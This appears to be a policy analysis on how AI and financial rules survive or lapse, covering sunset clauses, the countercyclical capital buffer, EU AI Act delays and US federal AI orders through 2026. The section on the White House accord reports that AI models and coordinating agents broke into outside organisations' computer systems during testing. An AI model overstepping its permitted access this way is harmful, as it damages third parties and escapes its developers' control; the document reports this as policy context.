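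Her change would remove the filibuster, but the House, the Senate and the president would still have to agree on one text. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, illustrates the problem. Congress gave some of the act's surveillance powers expiry dates, so it had to vote again to keep them. In 2015 it renewed the powers but ended the government's bulk collection of telephone records. In 2020 both houses passed versions of another renewal by wide margins, but President Trump threatened a veto, no final text was agreed, and three powers lapsed. A safety rule with majority support could lapse in the same way.

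Expiry is much less dangerous when it would hurt the regulated industry. Congress authorizes the fees that American drug companies pay for faster reviews for five years at a time, and it has renewed them each time since 1992 with the companies' support. It could copy this for AI by permanently requiring approval before release and putting an expiry date only on the tester's funding. Developers would then need the renewal as much as the tester did, because they could not release their systems without approval.

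### Mandatory studies and official critics

McDonnell prefers tools that don't put the existing rule at risk, such as mandatory studies. Dodd-Frank ordered agencies to study dozens of questions and, in most cases, to report to Congress. A study gives officials time to find out what happened, and it postpones new burdens until banks have begun to recover. The report can also revive attention after the crisis has faded. But the political will to act may disappear before the study is finished, so the deadline has to leave enough time for learning but not much more.

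He would give such studies more force by assigning them to independent experts instead of the agency that carries out the law. After about five years, the experts would judge the law by criteria in the statute and draft amendments, which could include complete repeal. This proposal resembles the reviewed version of the hypothetical testing duty.

The "regulatory contrarians" that McDonnell and Schwarcz favour would do similar work continuously. Examples include the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the US tax agency that takes up taxpayers' problems, and the inspectors general who audit federal departments. Contrarians don't write rules, so lobbyists have less reason to pressure them. McDonnell concedes that the hard part is getting an agency to listen.

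He thought the Office of Financial Research, which Dodd-Frank created within the Treasury, was potentially the most significant new contrarian, but by 2013 he was already disappointed in it. The members of its advisory committee were all economists, many with industry connections, and he thought few were likely to ask awkward questions. In 2018 the Treasury cut the office's staff by about a third. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in one night. Official contrarians are useful only while the government tolerates criticism, so they need secure funding and tenure as much as regulators do.

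### How the countercyclical buffer works

Reviewers and critics can only recommend a change, whereas an automatic trigger is supposed to make it. The most developed example is in banking. In 2010 the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes the Basel Accords, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer. Regulators require banks to hold extra capital when lending has grown unusually fast and relax the requirement in a downturn, so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

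The calculation starts with the credit-to-GDP gap. Statisticians add up the debts of households and non-financial companies, divide the total by a year's national output, and subtract the ratio's long-run trend. If private debt is 156 per cent of GDP and the trend is 150 per cent, the gap is 6 percentage points. The Basel guide sets the buffer at zero for gaps of up to 2 points and at 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets for gaps of 10 points or more. Between those values it rises in a straight line:

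buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8.

A gap of 6 points therefore gives 2.5% × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.25%. A bank with $400 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another $5 billion of capital. Banks normally get up to a year's notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect at once. A bank that falls short can stay open but must restrict dividends and bonuses.

The formula is only a guide. National regulators publish the gap and explain their decision, but they can set a different buffer, and they have gone both above and below the guide. In early 2016 China's gap was about 30 points, three times the level at which the formula gives the full buffer, and Chinese regulators required none. Britain's gap was well below zero then, so the formula gave a buffer of zero, but the Bank of England still raised the buffer to 1 per cent by late 2018 because it judged that risks had returned to a normal level. When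 the pandemic began in March 2020, the Bank cut the buffer to zero and estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. It had raised the buffer to 2 per cent by July 2023.

The Federal Reserve had never set its buffer above zero by the end of 2025. For most of that time, the guide also indicated a buffer of zero. American private debt had fallen relative to GDP after 2008, but the trend still reflected the earlier boom, so the gap was negative. This is a known flaw in the measure, because new risks can build up for years before the ratio rises above an inflated trend.

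McDonnell wanted a more or less automatic rule because he feared that officials with discretion would share the optimism of a boom. He also doubted that anyone could find a measure that was both accurate and hard to game. The buffer's record gives him some support on both points. China's regulators ignored a strong warning from the formula, and Britain's had to use their discretion because the formula gave them no warning. When the pandemic arrived, many countries had little or no buffer to release. A number of regulators have since begun to require a positive buffer in ordinary times, without waiting for the gap to widen, and to cut it in an emergency. The Basel Committee endorsed this approach in 2022.

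### Tightening AI safeguards when capabilities surge

Mehta adapts the countercyclical buffer to the models that developers use internally. Safeguards would tighten when AI capabilities were advancing quickly and relax when progress slowed. He proposes a Capability Surge Index in place of the credit gap. The index would mainly track how fast the leading developers' combined compute scores were rising, with each model's training compute adjusted for the model's independence and reach. It would also reflect how quickly results on standard tests of AI agents were improving and whether models had crossed preset danger levels. If the index rose, a government coordinator could require more independent audits, restrict a model's network access or limit how fast a developer expanded the model's use.

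AI changes faster than credit, so Mehta would measure changes over weeks or a few quarters. A single alarming test result could trigger tighter controls at once, even if the index had not yet risen. As in banking, the coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but would keep the final decision. A government that wanted its own developers to win a race could therefore ignore a surge in the index, as Chinese regulators ignored the credit gap.

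A binding formula would prevent that, but it would need better measurements than anyone has. Mehta concedes that there are no accounts to audit for AI capability, as there are for a bank, and that critics may see his scores as estimates built on estimates. He therefore wants to test the scores in exercises before relying on them.

He also argues, without testing it, that rules which visibly relax in calm periods are more likely to survive changes of government than rules that only get stricter. This is plausible, since companies have less reason to lobby for relief that will come anyway, and Britain did restore its buffer after releasing it. But the United States has required drug companies to wait for approval since 1962, without promising to relax the rule when medicine advances slowly.

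The promise also helps only if progress slows. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes striking advances in mathematics and coding in the year after California passed its frontier AI law. It also describes models that found and exploited unknown software flaws. If this pace continues, Mehta's safeguards would keep tightening, and developers would have little evidence that the promised relief would come. A legislature could still relax particular requirements when better evidence showed they were unnecessary, even if progress did not slow.

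Mehta also wants sunset clauses, but for a different reason from Romano's. A government could use a safety-reporting system for surveillance or to punish companies it disliked. He would therefore require legislators to renew the coordinator's mandate periodically, so that a hostile government could not automatically inherit it. This would limit an abusive coordinator, but it would also expose a good one to the danger at renewal that Coffee describes for banking laws.

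### Review duties in European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law both rely on scheduled review, and neither puts an expiry date on its main safety duties. As adopted in 2024, Article 112 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028 the Commission must assess whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. By August 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the whole Act and propose amendments if necessary. The Act stays in force even if the Commission is late or legislators ignore its advice. But the Commission reviews its own work without the independent panel that Romano and McDonnell both recommend.

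So far only the yearly review has fallen due. In June 2025 the Commission asked for views on both lists in a consultation on high-risk AI, and neither list had changed by the end of that year. Legislators later amended the Act through a separate law, outside the Article 112 timetable. *Future-Proof Regulation against the Test of Time*, a study of European telecoms rules, describes a similar weakness. Legislators had designed those rules to adapt, but the rules' survival depended less on their design than on later legislators' commitment to the original principles. That commitment declined, partly because legislators added new objectives.

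The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations without a new law, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments vote, objects within about three months. The Act requires the Commission to use this power when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it. Under a sunset clause, it would expire unless lawmakers renewed it.

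By the end of 2025 the Commission had not changed the threshold. There may be good reason to wait, since a higher threshold could exempt a dangerous model. But if the Commission doesn't respond to complaints from newly covered developers, legislators may take up the threshold themselves and could reopen other parts of the Act at the same time.

California gives its officials less power. Every year the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, including the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue line. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature must pass. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let state officials update the threshold by regulation. The present law prevents officials from quietly exempting a developer by raising the threshold, but also from responding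 quickly to more efficient training methods. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, so the procedure is still untested.

California's emergency services office must also begin publishing yearly summaries of the safety incidents that developers report. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see producing such evidence as a central purpose of the law, because legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may act too late if they wait. The summaries could serve the same purpose as McDonnell's mandatory studies and give each review new evidence to consider. If the first summary contains few incidents, legislators will need an independent way to tell whether the models behaved well or the companies did not look closely for problems.

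## What happened to US federal AI rules from 2023 to 2026

The main federal AI safety rules came from the president, so they could be ended without a new law, unlike the reviews California's legislature has ordered. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can bind private companies only where a statute gives the president that power, and a later president can revoke it by signing another order. Congress has written few AI rules of its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that members had introduced hundreds of AI bills since 2017, but that Congress had enacted fewer than 30 by May 2025, none of which gave an agency broad power to regulate AI.

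The federal record only partly supports the prediction that executive orders will disappear sooner than regulations and statutes. That prediction assumes that a rule's legal form decides how easily a government can undo it.

### The executive order of October 2023

The shock behind the first federal rules was a rapid gain in AI capabilities, with no accident comparable to a bank failure. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 the following March. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Biden's officials first negotiated voluntary promises on matters such as independent security testing and watermarks. Sixteen companies eventually made these promises, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*,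 an explainer by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave more than 50 federal agencies over 100 tasks.

One of those tasks, assigned to the commerce secretary, was to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models (Federal Register, 2023). A company had to describe its training plans and its protections against attackers, and say who held the finished model's weights, or parameters. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. The dangers listed in the order included helping with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and self-replication.

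The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report them too. At that speed, a cluster would reach the main model threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. The order let the commerce secretary change all of these thresholds.

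These requirements were modest. A developer could release a model without passing any test or waiting for permission. Until the government issued guidance on testing, a developer had to report only the tests it had chosen to run.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Developers began reporting in January 2024, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data*, although the Commerce Department would not say which companies had to comply. Industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation, and some Republicans in Congress thought the Act was never meant for collecting this kind of information. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation to establish the reporting requirements, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

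### What ended and what survived

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) gives it one line in a list of 78 measures. The opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules but does not mention AI. Trump needed no vote, hearing or public consultation to revoke it. Because Biden's order had amended an earlier emergency order on cyberattacks, Trump reported the revocation to Congress in a short letter that March.

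The duty to report safety tests ended immediately. A general freeze on new regulations stopped the unfinished rule that would have replaced it, along with a proposal to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on American computers.

Finishing those rules sooner might not have saved them. A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department published a final regulation called the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and some models' weights. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. That month Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary responsible, told his officials not to enforce it, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains. The department worked on another version but withdrew it in March 2026. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that a former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreements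 within the administration. A final regulation has more legal force than an executive order, but it still depends on officials who answer to the president. The rule was also so new that no company had yet reorganised its business around it.

The rules for the government's own use of AI fared much better. On January 23 Trump signed a second order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American "global AI dominance". Until those changes were final, agencies were to grant every available exemption. The order also gave the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI.

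The office replaced both memos in April 2025 and kept most of their content. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) compares the versions. Agencies must still appoint a chief AI officer. They must still test a system before using it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, assess its likely effects, monitor it and allow a person to intervene. The new memo no longer lists election infrastructure among the sensitive uses, and it moved the compliance deadline from December 2024 to April 2026. But it is stricter in one respect, because agencies that waive a safeguard now have to say so publicly.

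Legal form may explain part of this. Laws passed in 2020 and 2022 required the office to issue guidance on AI and most agencies to publish lists of their AI systems, so the office could not simply withdraw the memos. But the laws left the office a lot of freedom over the guidance's content. The two parties also disagreed less about this subject. Trump had issued his own order on trustworthy AI in government in 2020, and Biden's memos built on it. Because the memos had both a statutory basis and political agreement, nobody can tell which protected them more.

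The AI Safety Institute is a more useful comparison with the reporting duty, since Congress had created neither. The institute relied on the Commerce Department's existing powers, so it continued after the order ended, though with a new name and new priorities. The reporting duty also had no group of defenders comparable to the institute's. More than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, had asked Congress to give the institute a permanent legal basis, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped lead the campaign. Members of both parties had sponsored bills to do so.

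This contrast fits Patashnik's emphasis on constituencies better than it fits a purely legal explanation. The institute gave companies expert testing at public expense, and they could choose whether to work with it. They may have defended it because it could not compel them to do anything, so an agency with binding powers might not get the same support.

Revoking the order did not withdraw the technical guidance that agencies had already published under it, including advice on managing the risks of generative AI. That guidance stayed in use, though following it had always been voluntary for developers.

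### The reasons for revocation

During his campaign, Trump had promised to revoke the order. The 2024 Republican platform said it stifled innovation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) called the order's requirements unnecessarily burdensome and said they would "threaten American technological leadership". The administration set out its broader argument in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the administration saw AI as a race, mainly against China, that the United States was most likely to win if the government left commercial developers alone.

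Critics replied that the government was giving up its ability to see what developers were building. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, described the revocation as reversing the infrastructure Biden had created for testing frontier models. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reported that specialists disagreed about how this would affect companies. Some expected developers to resist safety work now that they were allowed to, while others thought careful developers would keep writing their own rules.

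The administration's complaint is more convincing about the order as a whole than about the safety reports. The order gave agencies over 100 tasks, which could well have led to many new demands on business, and the reports could have been a first step towards licensing. But the reporting duty covered only a few companies and mostly required information they already had. Trump did not identify any requirement that had slowed a developer in his January 23 order. The objection to using the Defense Production Act was stronger, because a duty that rests on a disputed reading of an old statute may not survive in court even if the president supports it.

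A president can end the reporting duty with a signature, and a later president could quickly restore it by demanding the same reports under the same Act, provided Congress keeps renewing it.

### The shock of April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it said was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company instead set up Project Glasswing, a $100 million coalition to help organisations strengthen their defences first. The head of the security company Palo Alto Networks said attackers now needed minutes, rather than days, to steal an organisation's most valuable data. Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, describes how the White House responded.

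Officials drafted an order that would have let developers voluntarily share a model with the government for up to 90 days before release, with no licences or penalties. Trump planned to sign it on May 21 but cancelled the ceremony after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, phoned him with objections from the industry. Trump told reporters the next morning that the order would get in the way of America's lead over China. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that other technology leaders had also called him.

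The episode shows that a shock may give reformers little time. Six weeks after a leading AI company called its own model too dangerous to sell, a few phone calls stopped a voluntary measure that officials had designed in consultation with the industry. Lee concluded on May 29 that federal AI safety regulation was on indefinite hold, but four days later Trump signed a narrower version of the measure.

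### What the June order requires

The new order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives firm instructions to federal agencies but none to developers. Agencies had 30 days to improve the defences of government computer systems and set up a clearinghouse to work with companies on finding and repairing software flaws, and 60 days to design a voluntary framework for frontier models.

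Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as operators of power or water systems. The public release may come later still. The order states that its section on the framework does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

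Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes the order as a marked change from Trump's largely hands-off approach. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. That is possible, since officials who test models regularly will have a better idea of what a law should require. But for now, a developer can refuse the government access without breaking any rule, and Trump or a successor can end the arrangement as easily as Trump ended Biden's.

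The order also lacks the main advantage of a simple limit, which is that everyone can see it. Biden's reporting duty began at a published amount of computing used in training. Under the new order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Such a test should be a better guide to danger than the amount of computing, and publishing it could help attackers. But if officials raised the threshold until it covered almost no models, outsiders might never find out.

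Some in the industry have also complained about the secrecy. In early August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies to clear up confusion about the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the administration did not publish the framework. Small developers will find it hard to prepare for rules they cannot read, or to defend those rules later.

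### The White House accord

From July 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during testing. OpenAI, for example, described how its agents had coordinated in an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The break-ins gave the public real incidents with victims, which had been missing in 2023. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called the break-ins part of the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

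On September 29 Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
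- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. It is not a law and sets no penalty for breaking a promise. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies how to test a model. The companies will meet regularly to write standards themselves, which could bring lawsuits from people who object to competitors coordinating this way. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that, as technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

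The administration argues that voluntary controls protect the public without slowing American companies down. They are also much quicker to arrange than a law, and companies can revise them as models change. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued at the signing that trust and innovation do not conflict, because customers trust a technology that is safe. On this view, a company has commercial reasons to keep the promise. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

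The commercial argument works best for failures that customers can see. It is weaker for a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm non-customers, and for a company that fears losing to a less careful rival. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) compares the accord with the voluntary commitments Biden obtained in 2023, when models were much less powerful. The new promises are more specific about auditors and boards, but after three years and two shocks, the federal government had returned to roughly the same method of obtaining voluntary commitments.

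The accord now has some deadlines. Officials met the companies on December 3 and announced that each company would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, according to CNA (2026). The companies are also to announce by that day how they will put the internal controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then.

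These dates make the accord easier to judge. In January anyone will be able to ask six companies whether they have hired an auditor, and any that have not will have to explain why while the break-ins are still recent. It will be harder to tell whether the auditors examined anything important, because each company chooses its own auditor and the reports go to its board. A company that falsely claimed to have met its commitments might be sued for deceiving customers or investors, but one that openly withdrew would face only criticism. Developers that never signed the accord have made no commitments under it.

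On October 4 Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. He had recently ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Four senior officials lead the force, including the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due in early February 2027. Like the mandatory studies McDonnell favours, the report could supply evidence for a law while the shock is still recent. But the force consists of the president's appointees, so it is no substitute for an independent panel, and he can dissolve it at any time.

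### Attempts to block state laws

A president can revoke an earlier president's order but not a state's law. Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it, can replace state law with federal law, which lawyers call preemption. A court can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution. The administration and its allies have tried both preemption and court challenges.

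In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a large budget bill that opponents could not filibuster. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Some Republicans thought their own states had valuable AI laws, and others worried that the ban would put popular grants for internet access at risk, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Tennessee has a law that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. One of its senators, Republican Marsha Blackburn, had negotiated a weaker version of the ban with Cruz but abandoned the deal and proposed removing the ban.

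The margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the ban, because even its supporters voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. The result was also provisional, as the title of Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* indicates. Still, the vote shows an advantage of having many kinds of AI law in many states. Musicians and rural internet users had no particular interest in frontier safety, but a ban broad enough to remove safety laws also threatened things they cared about. A ban limited to frontier models would not draw their opposition.

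Trump then tried to act without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department did so on January 9, 2026. He argued that developers could not compete with China if they had to get "50 different approvals from 50 different states", as Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reports. Sacks said the order was aimed at the most onerous state rules. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, called it an "illegal power grab", according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, and introduced a bill to block it.

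The concern about conflicting state rules is reasonable, and Congress has acted on it in other industries. When it deregulated airlines in 1978, it also barred states from regulating their prices, routes and services. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts that statute with the December order, which has no such law behind it. The task force therefore has to persuade judges, one case at a time, that a state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with an existing federal rule. Companies have to obey the state law until the task force wins.

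In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado over a state law on discrimination by AI systems. xAI argued that the law violated its freedom of speech and regulated business outside Colorado. The department argued that the law itself encouraged discrimination, partly because it exempted systems used to increase diversity, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). The department's argument would not help much against a law on testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, but xAI's argument about business outside the state might, since every large developer sells nationwide.

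In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress to try again, proposing a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new federal regulator. Congress had not enacted it by July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), and states kept passing AI laws through the autumn. Reformers want safety rules set by statute, but a federal statute blocking such rules would be just as hard to repeal.

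State laws have therefore held up better under federal pressure than federal rules did under a new president, partly because the president could not remove state laws alone. But the legislators who passed them hear from the same companies, and can postpone or rewrite a law before it takes effect.

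## How the EU and Colorado changed AI laws before they applied

The European Union and Colorado both adopted broad AI laws in the first half of 2024 and gave companies about two years to prepare for the main duties. Shortly before those duties were due to start, the EU postponed them and Colorado repealed most of them. Opponents in both places had an easier task than undoing a working law, because nobody had yet benefited from the duties and companies could point to real problems with starting on time.

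### Europe waits for its standards

The AI Act became law on August 1, 2024, and was due to apply in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, came first, in February 2025. Rules for general-purpose models followed that August. Another large part of the Act covers high-risk systems, meaning AI used in listed sensitive fields, such as hiring or credit, or as a safety part of regulated products, such as lifts. Their developers must manage risks, check training data, keep technical records and make sure a person can oversee the system. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for systems in products.

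The Act describes many of the duties in general terms. For example, a system must be accurate enough for its purpose, but the Act doesn't set a figure. Companies are supposed to find the details in harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, regulators presume that a company following such a standard complies with the law, but only after the Commission has checked the standard against the Act and listed it in the EU's official journal.

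The Commission asked in May 2023 for the standards to be ready by April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, when the first high-risk duties were due to start, according to a Council of the EU timeline. The timeline projected the first standards for the second half of 2026. Adam Leon Smith, a specialist involved in AI standards, wrote that the delay surprised few people doing the work. Hundreds of experts were writing rules with no precedent while arguing about working methods and who could take part.

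In October 2025 the two standards bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, decided to let drafts that did well in public consultation skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. They adopted one of the key standards, on quality management, on July 12, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The duties were due to apply three weeks later. Many national governments had also been late in naming the authorities that would enforce them.

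### What the 2026 regulation changed

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed a set of amendments in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Niestadt (2026) explains in a briefing for the European Parliament, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, that the Commission wanted to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of standards. For stand-alone systems, the duties would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than December 2027. For systems in products, they would start twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than August 2028. The final deadlines would apply even if the standards or guidance weren't ready.

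Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept only the final dates. This gave companies a firm date to plan for. It also meant that companies' experts, who help write the standards, could not delay their employers' duties by working slowly. The disadvantage is that the duties cannot start sooner if the standards are ready early.

EU negotiators reached a deal on May 7, 2026, after nine hours of talks, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). Parliament approved the text on June 16 and the Council on June 29. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on July 27, six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems would have started.

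| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

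The high-risk duties remain largely the same, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The rules for general-purpose models, the part of the Act that matters most for frontier safety, also barely changed. They kept their timetable, and the Commission gained the power to fine the developers of those models on August 2, 2026, as planned. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, had complained that the Commission's proposal did not raise the "outdated" compute threshold for models that pose systemic risk, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). The final regulation did not raise it either.

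Since February 2025, the Act had required companies to make sure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it. The Commission wanted to remove this duty from companies altogether, but legislators kept a weaker version. Companies must now support training but need not achieve any particular result, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Legislators also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. If it does so on time, the protection should be about the same. Michael McNamara, Parliament's lead negotiator, had warned during the talks that moving AI rules into laws for particular products could delay standards and amount to deregulation.

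Legislators rejected other parts of the Commission's plan. The Commission had proposed that developers who decide their product is exempt from the high-risk duties, although it is used in a sensitive field, should no longer have to enter it in a public database. Legislators kept this registration but reduced the detail required. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that negotiators also restored a strict limit on using sensitive personal data to look for bias. Civil society groups and the EU's data protection authorities had campaigned to keep registration, and the authorities had asked for strict limits on the data. Defenders of the rules with legal expertise and official standing could win changes in the details even when they could not stop the delay.

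### New bans and a stronger AI Office

Parliament insisted on the ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok had made large numbers of such images of women, and the scandal drew public attention to the problem and to identifiable victims. A developer breaks the ban if its system is meant to make such images, or if users can easily make them and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. The ban began to apply about four months after the regulation took effect, while the hiring and credit rules in the same Act do not apply until the end of 2027. Legislators can evidently respond to a new shock by tightening one rule while they loosen the rest of the law.

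The regulation also expands the AI Office's responsibilities to cover most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Developers of these systems therefore cannot seek out a lenient regulator among the national authorities. The Office can enter a company's premises, examine its records, order access to its systems and impose daily penalties until the company cooperates.

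However, the European Union gave the office these powers without securing the money to use them. The regulation requires "adequate resources" for the office but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure. The Commission estimated that its original proposal would require 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom could come from other work. The office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules but collects no regular fee, so a tight budget could leave it understaffed.

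### Products that may escape for good

The delay could exempt some products permanently. Under the original Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start does not have to comply unless its developer significantly changes its design. The regulation confirms that a company that sold even one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but private employers and lenders can keep using old systems.

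Delaying the deadline also extended the exemption for systems launched before it. A company that launched an automated hiring tool in November 2026 would have had to comply under the original timetable, but now it may never have to. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called this an incentive to rush products to market, especially the riskier ones, because they would face the most duties (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*).

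Fewer products may stay exempt than critics fear, because developers update AI software often. A company that rebuilds its hiring tool around a newer model might well lose the exemption, depending on which changes regulators count as significant. But legislators could have avoided enlarging the exemption by keeping August 2026 as the cut-off for old products and requiring anything launched later to comply from December 2027. Companies would have had the same extra time to prepare, without a reason to rush untested systems onto the market.

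### Repair or retreat?

The official explanation for the delay is that companies would have faced the duties without knowing how to meet them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the proposal was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The dates support her on the main point, because the standards that would have spelled out the duties had missed their first deadline before the Commission proposed any delay. Small companies would have found it hard to comply without them.

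Her explanation fits the rest of the package less well. Slaughter and May's *EU announces major digital and data simplification package* says the Commission had publicly insisted it would not delay the Act, then reversed its position after intense lobbying and apparent pressure from the Trump administration. The trade publication Verdict reports that the US mission to the EU lobbied against the voluntary code accompanying the Act, that Trump threatened tariffs over European digital rules, and that 46 chief executives of major European companies signed a letter to Brussels. It also cites an estimate by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that large technology companies spent more than €151 million lobbying in Brussels in 2025. By the same groups' count, quoted by Soares, 69 per cent of the Commission's meetings that year were with business and 16 per cent with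 non-profit organisations.

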